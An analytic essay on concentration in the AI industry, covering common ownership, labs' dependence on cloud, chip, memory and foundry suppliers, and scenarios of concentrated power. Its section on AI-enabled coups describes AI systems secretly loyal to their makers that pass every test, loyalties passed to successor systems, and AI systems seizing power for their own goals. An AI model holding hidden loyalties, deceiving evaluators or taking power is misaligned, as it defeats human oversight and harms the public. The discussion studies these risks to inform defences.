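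The dispute since then has mostly concerned the MHHI delta, which depends on market shares as well as ownership. An airline's share of a route can change for the same reasons as its fares, so fares and the delta could move together even if ownership had no effect. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tested this by altering the index. It still had a strong link to fares when they combined real market shares with false ownership data, but no significant link when they combined real ownership data with false market shares. They concluded that market shares had produced the original result.

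They also questioned how the original study handled bankruptcy. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters, and the study assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders kept their full control and claim on profits. When Dennis and colleagues removed either the control or the claim, the link between common ownership and fares became much weaker. The link also lost statistical significance when they assumed that investors influence managers by threatening to sell their shares, or by other means that don't require votes.

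Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”*, replied that the test with false market shares contained a mistake. The test fixed each airline's market share at its level in one chosen quarter but set it to zero whenever the airline left the route. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves. The other's share stays fixed at 50 percent, so the shares no longer add up to 100 percent. The altered index drops because an airline left, even if no investor has bought or sold stock.

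They built a corrected version that compared only airlines present on a route in two consecutive quarters. In this version, a rise of 0.1 in the average profit weight was associated with fares about 0.6 to 0.85 percent higher, a stronger link than in their original study. The reply is convincing on that test because the error follows from simple arithmetic. But the result still depends partly on how much power the shareholders of a bankrupt airline have, which the correction doesn't settle.

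### Evidence from outside the airline industry

Evidence from banking gives the theory less support. Backus and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jacob Gramlich and Serafin Grundl that found no strong direct link between profit weights and retail banking prices. An earlier study of banks in a similar setting had reported that common ownership raised prices.

Lysle Boller and Fiona Scott Morton avoided the problem of market shares by studying share prices. When a company joins a stock index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares, and many of those funds already own its competitors. Its ownership therefore changes for a reason that has little to do with how it competes. Backus and colleagues report that these additions caused unusual movements in competitors' share prices, and that the movements were related to profit weights but not to simpler counts of shared investors. This suggests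 that stock market investors expect common ownership to matter. It is weaker evidence about customers, since Boller and Scott Morton didn't measure the prices customers paid.

Backus and colleagues also warn against testing the theory by comparing prices with the MHHI. If companies compete by setting prices for distinct products, that comparison can show a positive or negative link even when common ownership has no effect. They recommend studying the profit weights directly, which doesn't require defining a market. For Google and Anthropic, the weights of 0.137 and 0 are more informative than the 69 points because they don't change with the list of labs.

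The theory also requires a mechanism by which investors' interests influence the managers who set prices. According to a seminar paper on the FTC's website, any wish for softer competition has to be reflected in managers' pay. Azar and colleagues think investors could also soften competition simply by not pushing managers to compete harder. In their data, the link between shared ownership and fares came from each airline's largest and longest-term shareholders, as expected if influence requires a sizeable stake.

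The evidence suggests that common ownership sometimes raises prices by a few percent. It isn't strong enough to justify treating an MHHI delta like an equal rise in HHI from a merger, because managers of companies with shared investors, unlike those of merged companies, don't have to answer to a single owner.

### Index funds and founder control

Index funds will probably become important owners of AI labs as more labs go public. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are already listed. A fund that tracks the whole market would own part of each, as it does with airlines.

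Those funds will have less power over these labs than over an airline, because founders control most of the ordinary votes at all four companies. If a founder has all the effective control and owns no part of a competitor, the profit weights on competitors are zero, however many shares index funds hold. Backus and colleagues note that special classes of shares can eliminate investors' influence. The airline results could still apply if founders let large investors guide them, but nobody has shown this at an AI lab.

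Even among ordinary companies, the largest index funds may not weaken competition. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, reexamined the airline data, separating investors' holdings in other airlines from their holdings in other industries. Fares rose with holdings in other airlines and fell with holdings in other industries. Ownership by the three largest fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) was associated with lower fares, while ownership by other shared investors was associated with higher fares.

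A VoxEU article explains that one industry can affect a broadly diversified fund's investments in others. High fares, for example, might help a fund's airlines but hurt its hotels. This matters for AI because the labs' largest shared owners earn most of their money elsewhere in the supply chain.

### Whether suppliers want less competition among labs

Unlike an index fund, a supplier that invests in labs also earns money from what they buy. A price war between two labs would reduce their profits, but lower prices might attract more users, and the labs would then need more computers. A supplier with stakes in both labs could gain more from the extra sales than it lost on its stakes.

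Nvidia's position shows how small the ownership effect can be. It owns about 3.5 percent of OpenAI, so a price war that cost OpenAI $1 billion of profit would cost Nvidia $35 million through its shares. At a gross margin of 70 percent, Nvidia would recover that by selling another $50 million of chips. If the price war increased the use of AI even modestly, Nvidia would probably gain.

Amazon has more to lose from a price war. It owns about 14.5 percent of Anthropic, so a $1 billion fall in Anthropic's profit would cost it $145 million. At an assumed 30 percent margin on the computers it rents out, Amazon would need about $480 million in additional rentals to make up the loss. It also takes a fee when its cloud customers buy Claude, and lower prices would reduce that income unless customers bought much more. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon would gain from a price war.

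Suppliers have another reason to want several labs. If two labs merged, they could train one model instead of two and buy fewer chips. A single dominant lab could also bargain harder over prices or design its own chips. This gives Nvidia a good reason to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, even if it expects only an ordinary return on the shares. That may not have been its motive, though, since shares in two fast-growing companies are attractive anyway.

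The argument is weaker during a shortage. A supplier that already sells everything it makes can benefit from more orders only by raising its prices, and it has to decide which labs to serve first. It could favour one lab even if it wants several to survive. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested".

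Google's incentives are different because it competes with Anthropic directly. Suppose a customer would pay Anthropic $100 for Claude. Serving that customer takes $40 of computing, half of it rented from Google at a 30 percent margin, and Anthropic makes a profit of $30. Google makes $6 in profit on the rental, and its 13.7 percent stake gives it $4.11 of Anthropic's profit. If Google wins the customer with Gemini instead and makes the same $30 profit, it is only $19.89 better off.

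In this invented example, Google's supply contract reduces its incentive to compete with Anthropic more than its shares do. The $10.11 that Google gives up is about 34 percent of Anthropic's profit on the sale, so Google would act as if it put a weight of 0.34 on Anthropic's profit. The MHHI delta would then be about 169 points, compared with 69 for the stake alone. Treating the rental income as a financial interest is easier to defend than treating dependence as control, because the analyst can in principle calculate it from prices and costs. But cloud companies rarely publish their margins on individual customers. In a shortage, Google could also rent the same machines to someone else, which would bring the figure back toward 69.

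## Testing what happens when a supplier is lost or refuses to sell

An analyst can measure how exposed labs are to a supplier without using an index. The analyst assumes the supplier is gone, then estimates how much of each lab's computing would stop immediately, how much of its planned growth would stop, and how long replacing the supplier would take.

The loss of installed computers and the loss of future deliveries need separate estimates. A cloud company can switch off machines that a lab is using today. Nvidia, SK Hynix and TSMC mostly can't, because the chips they have already delivered keep running in someone else's data centre. Losing one of these companies stops deliveries of new chips. The labs would notice only after a delay, since, according to Epoch AI, new hardware can take weeks or months to start operating after it is delivered.

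Labs are growing so fast that missing deliveries soon matter a great deal. Suppose a lab plans to multiply its computing power by g each year, and one supplier provides a share f of the new capacity. If that supplier's deliveries stop, then after t years the lab falls short of its plan by

shortfall = f × (1 − 1/gᵗ)

The five leading labs' combined computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If a lab growing at that rate lost all its deliveries, it would have half of its planned capacity after six months and a quarter after a year, even with every existing chip still working.

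### Losing a cloud provider

Removing Microsoft at the end of 2025 would have stopped up to 80 percent of OpenAI's computing, or 23 percent of the five labs' total, and little of any other lab's. Removing Amazon would have stopped roughly half of Anthropic's. The effect of removing Google depends on the cause. A technical failure across its data centres would have stopped nearly all of Google DeepMind's computing and up to 54 percent of Anthropic's, together about 36 percent of the five labs' total. If Google had instead refused to serve other labs, DeepMind would have lost none of its computing.

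By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic also relied heavily on SpaceX. The estimate that SpaceX supplied 38 percent of Anthropic's computing assumed that payments were still at the rate set in June. But Cape Fear Advisors found that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, or about $5.03 billion. That would be 51 percent of Anthropic's computing bill if both companies recorded the payments in the same quarter.

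The time needed to replace a cloud provider depends mainly on whether anyone has spare machines. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and it began receiving capacity that month. This was possible because the data centre already existed and SpaceX had trouble using it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centres.

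Without such luck, replacement takes much longer. OpenAI first agreed to use Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and was apparently still moving its work there 17 months later. The wait could be longer still if a lab needs a new data centre with its own power supply, since Akimitsu reports that a typical new US power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. Contracts with several clouds reduce the risk, but Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that contracted capacity may not yet have power and permits, in which case it can't serve as a backup in an emergency.

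### Losing Nvidia

If Nvidia stopped supplying chips, every lab could keep running its existing computers, but most would struggle to add more. OpenAI and SpaceXAI would lose nearly all their new capacity, and Meta's lab would probably lose most of its new capacity. Anthropic would lose perhaps half or more, because it now rents so much from SpaceX. DeepMind would lose little, because Google relies mostly on its own TPUs.

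The loss would also free up Nvidia's large shares of HBM and advanced packaging. Google, Amazon and AMD could bid for both and order more of their own chips. Labs would then have to adapt their software to these chips. Anthropic already trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it could adapt faster than a lab that has always used Nvidia's. Such a lab would probably need more than a year to replace Nvidia's chips fully, though this is a judgment based on how slowly labs have changed clouds.

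Chinese labs have already been through a partial version of this test. When US export controls cut Nvidia's official sales to China, the chips already there kept working and Chinese companies found other sources. The controls probably slowed the labs, but losing official access to the largest chip designer did not stop them from competing.

### Losing a memory maker during a shortage

SK Hynix had about half of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026. Its loss would eventually cut AI chip production by about half unless Samsung and Micron could make more, which they have little room to do. *Memory Supply Tightens* cites a DigiTimes report, based on unnamed sources, that all three companies have committed their entire 2027 output. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung was already meeting a record-low share of customers' orders.

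The effect on each lab would depend on who got the remaining memory. Based on 2025 shares, Nvidia would lose 28 percent of its supply if it outbid everyone else for the surviving half, and 72 percent if every other buyer kept its full amount. Labs using Google's and Amazon's chips would receive almost no new ones in the first case and be almost unaffected in the second. Purchase contracts therefore matter as much as market shares. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity.

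New memory factories take years to build. SK Hynix expects its HBM packaging line in Indiana to have a working cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029, three years after the company gave that date, according to *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (The Korea Times, 2026). *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity* (Saleem, 2026) reports that the biggest new South Korean sites will need about a decade to become fully operational. SK Hynix has brought forward its plans for another site, at Yongin, by 12 years, but *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company still doesn't expect to meet demand.

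Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites analysts who expect supply to cover only about 60 percent of demand at the end of 2027. SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last through 2030. But a company negotiating long contracts benefits if its customers expect scarcity, and customers may be ordering more than they need to secure supply. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' fears of a glut. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors doubted that AI spending would keep growing. If those investors are right, losing a memory maker in 2028 would do much less damage than losing one now.

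### Losing TSMC

Losing TSMC would stop production of nearly all new AI chips, whoever designed them, so all five labs would stop growing within months. Samsung and Intel could eventually make up part of the loss. Companies other than TSMC have 5 to 15 percent of the world's most advanced manufacturing capacity, and the four largest US chip designers used only 10 to 12 percent of the world total in 2025. If they outbid phone makers for the non-TSMC capacity, the designers could in principle replace between two-fifths and all of the processors they bought that year.

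The four designers would have a harder time finding packaging outside TSMC. If TSMC does 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging, other companies' capacity equals only about 13 percent of what the designers used in 2025. If TSMC's share is 72 percent, the lowest estimate, other companies' capacity equals about 46 percent. The designers would also have to adapt their chips to another company's factory before using any of this capacity.

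Fully replacing TSMC would probably take three to ten years. That range is inferred from the memory projects, and the lower end may be optimistic because the Indiana line only packages memory and doesn't make processors.

If a shortage cut chip supplies to every lab equally, labs whose owners have large data centres would suffer less. DeepMind was using an estimated 46 percent of Google's running AI chips at the end of 2025, so Google could more than double DeepMind's computing by taking chips from its advertising business and cloud customers. Meta could do much the same for its lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to supply extra chips, and Anthropic could lose some that it rents from Google.

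| Supplier removed | Computing that stops at once | New capacity that stops | Time to replace | Labs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud, end of 2025 | up to 80% of OpenAI's | up to 80% of OpenAI's | months to well over a year | mainly OpenAI |
| Nvidia | almost none | most at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta; perhaps half or more at Anthropic; little at DeepMind | probably more than a year | all except DeepMind |
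| SK Hynix | none | about half of all AI chips, unevenly divided | about three years or more | all, depending on their chip supplier |
| TSMC | none | nearly all at first; later 54–87% of the 2025 level | roughly three to ten years | all five |

### Why a cheap input can stop production

A short derivation shows why an input's price matters only in proportion to its share of a product's cost. Let C be the cost of making one chip, pᵢ the price of input i, and xᵢ the amount of it in each chip. If the price rises by one cent, the chip costs xᵢ cents more. Expressing both changes as percentages gives the standard result that Akimitsu uses:

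∂ln C / ∂ln pᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / C = θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the input's share of the cost. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 of gallium, so θᵢ is 0.0001. If gallium becomes ten times as expensive, the chip costs $9 more to make, an increase of 0.09 percent.

A missing input has a different effect. If each chip needs a fixed amount aᵢ of every input and the factory has Xᵢ available, the most it can make is

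output = min(X₁/a₁, X₂/a₂, …, Xₙ/aₙ)

The cost share doesn't appear in this formula. A 40 percent cut in the gallium supply would reduce output by 40 percent if gallium was already the limiting input and the factory had no stocks or substitutes.

A chipmaker would pay far more than $1 for an input if going without it meant losing a chip worth thousands. In an ordinary shortage, it could therefore outbid the makers of cheaper products. It would go without the input only if sellers refused to sell at any price or if almost none was available. So for very cheap inputs, government bans and physical disasters are a more serious threat than a supplier that raises its prices.

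China's gallium controls were a limited test of this argument. After China required export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, the price outside China rose sharply, as Akimitsu reports. But the leading labs' computing power quadrupled in 2025, so the ban did not stop the production of AI chips. The test was limited because the ban applied to the United States, while most AI chips come from Taiwan. A total export ban would be much more serious, because only about 9 of the 909 tonnes of primary gallium produced worldwide in 2025 came from outside China.

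For memory, price matters as well as availability. HBM accounted for about 60 percent of what the four large designers spent on chip components in 2025, so doubling its price would raise their component costs by about 60 percent. The effect on a lab would be smaller because Nvidia's production costs are less than 30 percent of its selling prices, which makes HBM at most about 18 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip. If Nvidia passed on the extra cost dollar for dollar, its chips would cost up to 18 percent more.

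The memory shortage helped raise SK Hynix's operating profit to about 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Ganglani also reports that expensive memory was reducing electronics companies' profits and pressuring phone and computer makers to raise prices. AI companies can afford to pay more for memory than most of these buyers, so for now the shortage limits how fast the labs can grow but does not cut off their supply.

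### Accidents, refusals and government orders

A missing delivery can have very different consequences depending on its cause. An earthquake at a chip factory affects every customer, including any the owner would rather protect. The damage can also spread in both directions along a supply chain. Akimitsu cites research showing that the 2011 earthquake in Japan hurt the suppliers of affected companies as well as their customers.

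A supplier that refuses to sell can choose which customer to cut off, but it loses that customer's revenue and may have to give notice. Under the October 2026 terms, SpaceX can't leave one of its two agreements with Anthropic before early April 2027, or the other before the end of May 2027, which gives Anthropic a few months to look for other machines.

A government can block a sale that both the buyer and the supplier want, and its decision usually depends on the buyer's nationality. US controls cut off Chinese labs but not American ones, regardless of what Nvidia would have earned from selling to both. Buying from several suppliers therefore offers a lab little protection if they are all subject to the same government's orders.

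Courts can also interrupt supply without meaning to affect a lab. According to TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, a lawsuit in July 2026 sought to shut down gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, alleging that SpaceX lacked the required permits. Anthropic rents part of its computing capacity there and could lose that capacity if the turbines were shut down.

### When refusing a rival pays

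Economists long disagreed about whether a supplier could gain by shutting out its customers' competitors. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, explain the objection made by the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who were sceptical of many antitrust cases. They argued that a monopolist over an essential input can already take the whole monopoly profit through the input's price, so it does not need to take over its customers' market. Efficient customers also make the input more valuable.

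Rey and Tirole answer that the monopolist may be unable to keep a promise. Suppose one company supplies all the computing for two identical labs, at a cost to itself of $40 a unit. Together the labs can sell Q units to the public at a price of 100 − Q dollars. The most profitable plan is to sell 30 units at $70, for a total profit of $900. The supplier could keep all of that profit by charging each lab $1,050 for 15 units.

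But once lab B has signed, the supplier and lab A can secretly agree on 22.5 units for A, which lowers the public price to $62.50. The supplier and A together make about $506 on A's sales instead of $450, while B has paid $1,050 for computing that brings in only $937.50. If B expects this, it won't pay $1,050. Each lab ends up buying 20 units, the price is $60, and the supplier earns $800. By merging with lab A and refusing to serve B, the supplier could raise its profit to the full $900, and the public price would rise to $70.

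The supplier gains more from refusing to sell when more labs compete. With five identical labs, it would earn only $500, so supplying just its own lab would bring in another $400. A rule requiring the supplier to offer every lab the same terms could backfire, because it would help the supplier keep its promise and charge monopoly prices.

Rey and Tirole also explain why a supplier with its own lab might keep selling to rivals. If the rivals can buy an inferior substitute, refusing to sell to them would send them to it, so the supplier may earn more by selling them a limited amount. Customers who fear unfair treatment may also leave before it happens. AT&T separated its equipment business in 1995, when it was about to compete with the regional phone companies that bought much of that equipment. According to Rey and Tirole, those companies might otherwise have looked for another supplier.

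The theory fits chip manufacturing better than cloud computing. TSMC is close to a monopoly but has no frontier lab of its own to favour. Google, Amazon and SpaceX all develop models, but a lab that one of them refuses can try to rent from another. The suppliers with the most power to shut labs out therefore tend to have the weakest motive. But a refusal by a cloud company becomes more dangerous during a shortage, when the others may have no machines to spare.

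### Google, Amazon and SpaceX

A simple comparison shows when one of these companies would gain by refusing a rival lab. If the rival can't find other machines, refusing pays when

d × m > r + s

Here d is the share of the rival's lost customers who would move to the supplier's own lab, and m is the profit on each customer who moves. For each customer the rival loses, the supplier gives up r, its profit from renting out the machines, and s, its share of the rival's lost profit.

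In the earlier invented example of Google and Anthropic, m is $30, r is $6 and s is $4.11. Google would gain by refusing only if more than 34 percent of the customers Anthropic lost switched to Gemini. If Google could rent the machines to someone else at the same profit, r would fall to zero and the threshold would fall to 14 percent. A shortage of machines therefore increases Google's ability to hurt Anthropic and its incentive to do so.

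Google's behaviour so far suggests it would rather supply Anthropic than cut it off. Epoch AI found that five companies had issued about $15.2 billion of loans to build data centres for Anthropic's TPUs, and Google had promised support if the operator, Fluidstack, stopped paying its rent. A company that planned to cut off a rival would have little reason to help finance the rival's computers. Google could still favour DeepMind in less visible ways, such as giving it the newest chips first.

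Amazon has less to gain from a refusal. It owns slightly more of Anthropic than Google does, and Epoch AI judges Amazon's own AI lab to be much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Few customers who lost access to Claude would be likely to choose Amazon's models, so d is probably small. Amazon would also lose the largest outside customer for its Trainium chips.

In theory, SpaceX has the strongest motive to refuse to sell to Anthropic. It has no known stake in Anthropic, so s is zero, and it told US regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". If that is true, r is also close to zero, and SpaceX would gain from refusing if even a few of Anthropic's customers moved to Grok.

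But SpaceX made that statement while arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make the machines sound easy to rent. Replacing Anthropic's roughly $3.1 billion a month would be difficult, because SpaceX would need more than three new customers the size of Google. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). The startup Reflection AI pays $150 million (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

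SpaceX is therefore more likely to use its right to end the agreements to bargain with Anthropic. If computing capacity is still scarce in early 2027, SpaceX could threaten to give notice unless Anthropic pays more. If other clouds have spare capacity by then, Anthropic could make the same threat to get a lower price.

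## What the measurements imply for scenarios of concentrated power

A lab that loses a supplier may lose customers or fall behind its rivals. Some researchers worry about a much larger loss, in which advanced AI lets a handful of people make decisions that voters, companies and governments now share. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways this could happen. People might use AI to seize control of a government, or a company or country might become rich enough to ignore everyone else. Those in power might also use AI to keep the public from understanding events and organising against them. The profile calls the economic routes quite speculative.

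An HHI doesn't measure political power, but some of the other measurements can show whether the conditions for a scenario exist.

| Scenario | Most useful measurement | Effect of shared suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| One lab pulls far ahead | shares of computing, adjusted for how well labs use it | probably slow the leader for a while |
| A supplier or investor gains leverage over several labs | supplier overlap, contract terms, time to replace | make it more likely |
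| A government directs the industry through a few firms | which government can give orders to each lab and supplier | make it more likely |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | who can use or alter the AI in critical systems | could help or hurt |

### One lab pulls far ahead

An 80,000 Hours profile describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. The first lab to automate its research could then widen its lead over competitors that had been only months behind. In the profile's hypothetical example, a company called Apex AI wants to merge with a rival, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power used to train and run American AI systems.

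The industry was some way from that at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two labs with the most computing power, together had 54 percent of the five leading labs' total and a smaller share of the American total.

However, hardware shares would not show a lead that came from better software. Suppose OpenAI learned to get ten times as much work from each chip and no other lab did. The HHI for chips would stay at 2,219, but OpenAI would be doing 80 percent of the work. An HHI based on work done would be about 6,500, or 1.5 effective labs. An analyst therefore also needs evidence of how productive each lab's research is, which is hard to get because labs use some models internally without releasing them.

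Shared suppliers would limit how quickly the leader could add chips. Its rivals would already have contracts for much of the supply, and Nvidia would rather sell to several labs than depend on one. But as those contracts expired, a lab that earned far more from each chip could outbid everyone else for new chips. The delay would help the other labs only if they could copy the leader's methods.

The feedback loop may also turn out to be weak. 80,000 Hours accepts that it could fade quickly and let slower labs catch up. Closed models led open-weight ones by only about four months in early 2026, which suggests that staying far ahead has been hard so far. That short lead is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI did most of the research.

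### A supplier gains leverage over several labs

A supplier that serves two labs risks fairly little revenue by threatening one of them, because it can rent the same machines to the other. Threatening both at once would put both labs' payments at risk. A shared supplier is therefore more likely to use its leverage to get similar favourable terms from each lab, such as early access to models or information about its plans, than to shut both down.

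A supplier's threat to cut off a lab is also less believable if the supplier needs the lab's money. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX got about 34.5 percent of its revenue from Anthropic, while Microsoft got about 11 percent from OpenAI, so SpaceX would find it much harder to give up its customer.

Leverage can also extend to labs that don't exist yet. Vaithyanathan points out that a new lab's most credible funders are often the established labs' commercial partners. A table of current labs leaves out any startup that couldn't get funding or computers on acceptable terms.

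A supplier may also influence a lab through the government. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). That same week, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

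This is weak evidence that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor. Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic and earned money from selling Claude, so it stood to lose from the withdrawal. Its warning may have been sincere. But officials probably take a major partner's warning more seriously than a stranger's, and that kind of influence doesn't appear in a table of votes and contracts.

### A government directs the labs

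On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

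David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, which news reports identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other companies' public models.

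The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export regulations that let the department impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

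OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On June 26, it confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) argues that the news showed the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

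President Trump also signed an executive order in June that set out a more regular process. Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers then give the government access for 30 days before releasing those models to "trusted partners". The order calls the process voluntary, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* highlights a clause stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

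Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a voluntary process could still concentrate power. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say when anyone else must get access. The White House and a few leading labs could therefore decide together who uses the best models, which would strengthen the president and protect the labs from smaller competitors. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, worries more about the labs' vulnerability to government pressure. An administration that can block a lab's revenue can demand concessions, including limits on what its models may tell users.

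Outsiders can't easily judge which of these arguments fits the facts, because the rules are secret. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework even prevents labs from sharing models with other governments.

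The Pentagon pressured Anthropic in a different way. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company's products from military purchasing.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear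 the case in October, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Whether labs under one government are independent

American labs set prices independently, but they are much less independent of the US government. A failure across Google's data centres at the end of 2025 would have stopped about 36 percent of the five leading labs' computing. The US government has jurisdiction over all five labs, so in principle it could restrict them all by sending each one a letter. The country index of 10,000 reflects this exposure. Adding another American lab would lower the HHI for labs but would not change the country index.

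Governments can use shared suppliers to influence labs they have no direct authority over, as the US did to Chinese labs with chip controls. Shared suppliers matter even for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because anyone who downloads a large model still needs powerful computers to run it.

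Labs can resist a government. Anthropic refused the government's initial request about Fable, held out against the Pentagon's terms and won one of two court rulings. The Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days. Rozenshtein noted at the time that a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle.

The US government's tie to each lab is best graded "influence" on the scale of control, influence or none, because the government can block a release but doesn't choose what the labs build. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 shows that the government can exert this influence without a public order, so counting only formal orders would understate it.

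### A small group uses AI to seize power

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, so soldiers or officials can stop one by refusing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that openly obey one person. The leaders of an AI lab could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, pass every test, and act after the military deploys them. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and strategy.

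80,000 Hours adds that AI systems with secret loyalties could pass them on to the systems they help build. It also notes that small forces have seized power in the past by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Its profile isn't independent support for the argument, since Hadshar worked on both. Both arguments depend on AI becoming much more capable and on governments giving it important military work.

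Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. How much this helps depends on what a plotter needs. Suppose a military uses n providers, and each has a probability p of supplying a system with a hidden loyalty. Suppose there is also a probability q that one person can corrupt all of them at once. If the plot fails unless every system is corrupt, the chance of success is

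P = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

With three providers, a p of 10 percent and a q of zero, the chance is 0.1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single provider. If q is 2 percent, the chance rises to about 2.1 percent. That is still much safer than relying on one provider, but the small shared weakness makes success about 21 times as likely. A cloud company that hosts all three could create such a weakness if one of its insiders could tamper with the models.

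If one corrupt system is enough for a coup, adding providers increases the risk. When each of three providers has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, even when q is zero. Having several providers is safer only if the honest systems, or the people running them, can stop the corrupt one.

These invented probabilities show which facts matter. An analyst would need to know which models the government and military use for critical work, who can alter those models, and whether they run on the same computers. An analyst can't learn any of this from shares of customers or chips, and governments keep much of it secret.

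The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why it is hard to decide whom to guard against. The appeals court's concern resembles the fear of secret loyalties, since a developer that can change its model might turn it against the user. But Davidson and colleagues also worry about officials, and a lab that refuses some military uses can restrain them. Excluding that lab leaves the government with fewer providers and removes a possible check on officials.

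A later reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* raises another danger, that AI systems with goals of their own could take power for themselves instead of for the plotters. The plotters would have to trust these systems and couldn't easily use other people to control them. 80,000 Hours thinks that fear of this might discourage some people from attempting a coup.

### How shared suppliers can limit power

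Concentrated supply can also make AI easier to oversee. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is a good target for regulation because large data centres are easy to detect and chips are easy to count. A supplier can also deny chips to a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with data or ideas. The paper lists the small number of chip suppliers as another advantage for regulators, but warns that controls on computing could themselves concentrate power.

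Concentration would make it easier to check compliance with a limit on large training runs. Based on ownership at the end of 2025, an inspector could cover 71 percent of the world's AI computing by visiting the five US hyperscalers. Adding CoreWeave would raise this to 75 percent. Records from the three makers of high-bandwidth memory could help account for nearly all new AI chips. With hundreds of suppliers, the same checks would be slower and easier to evade.

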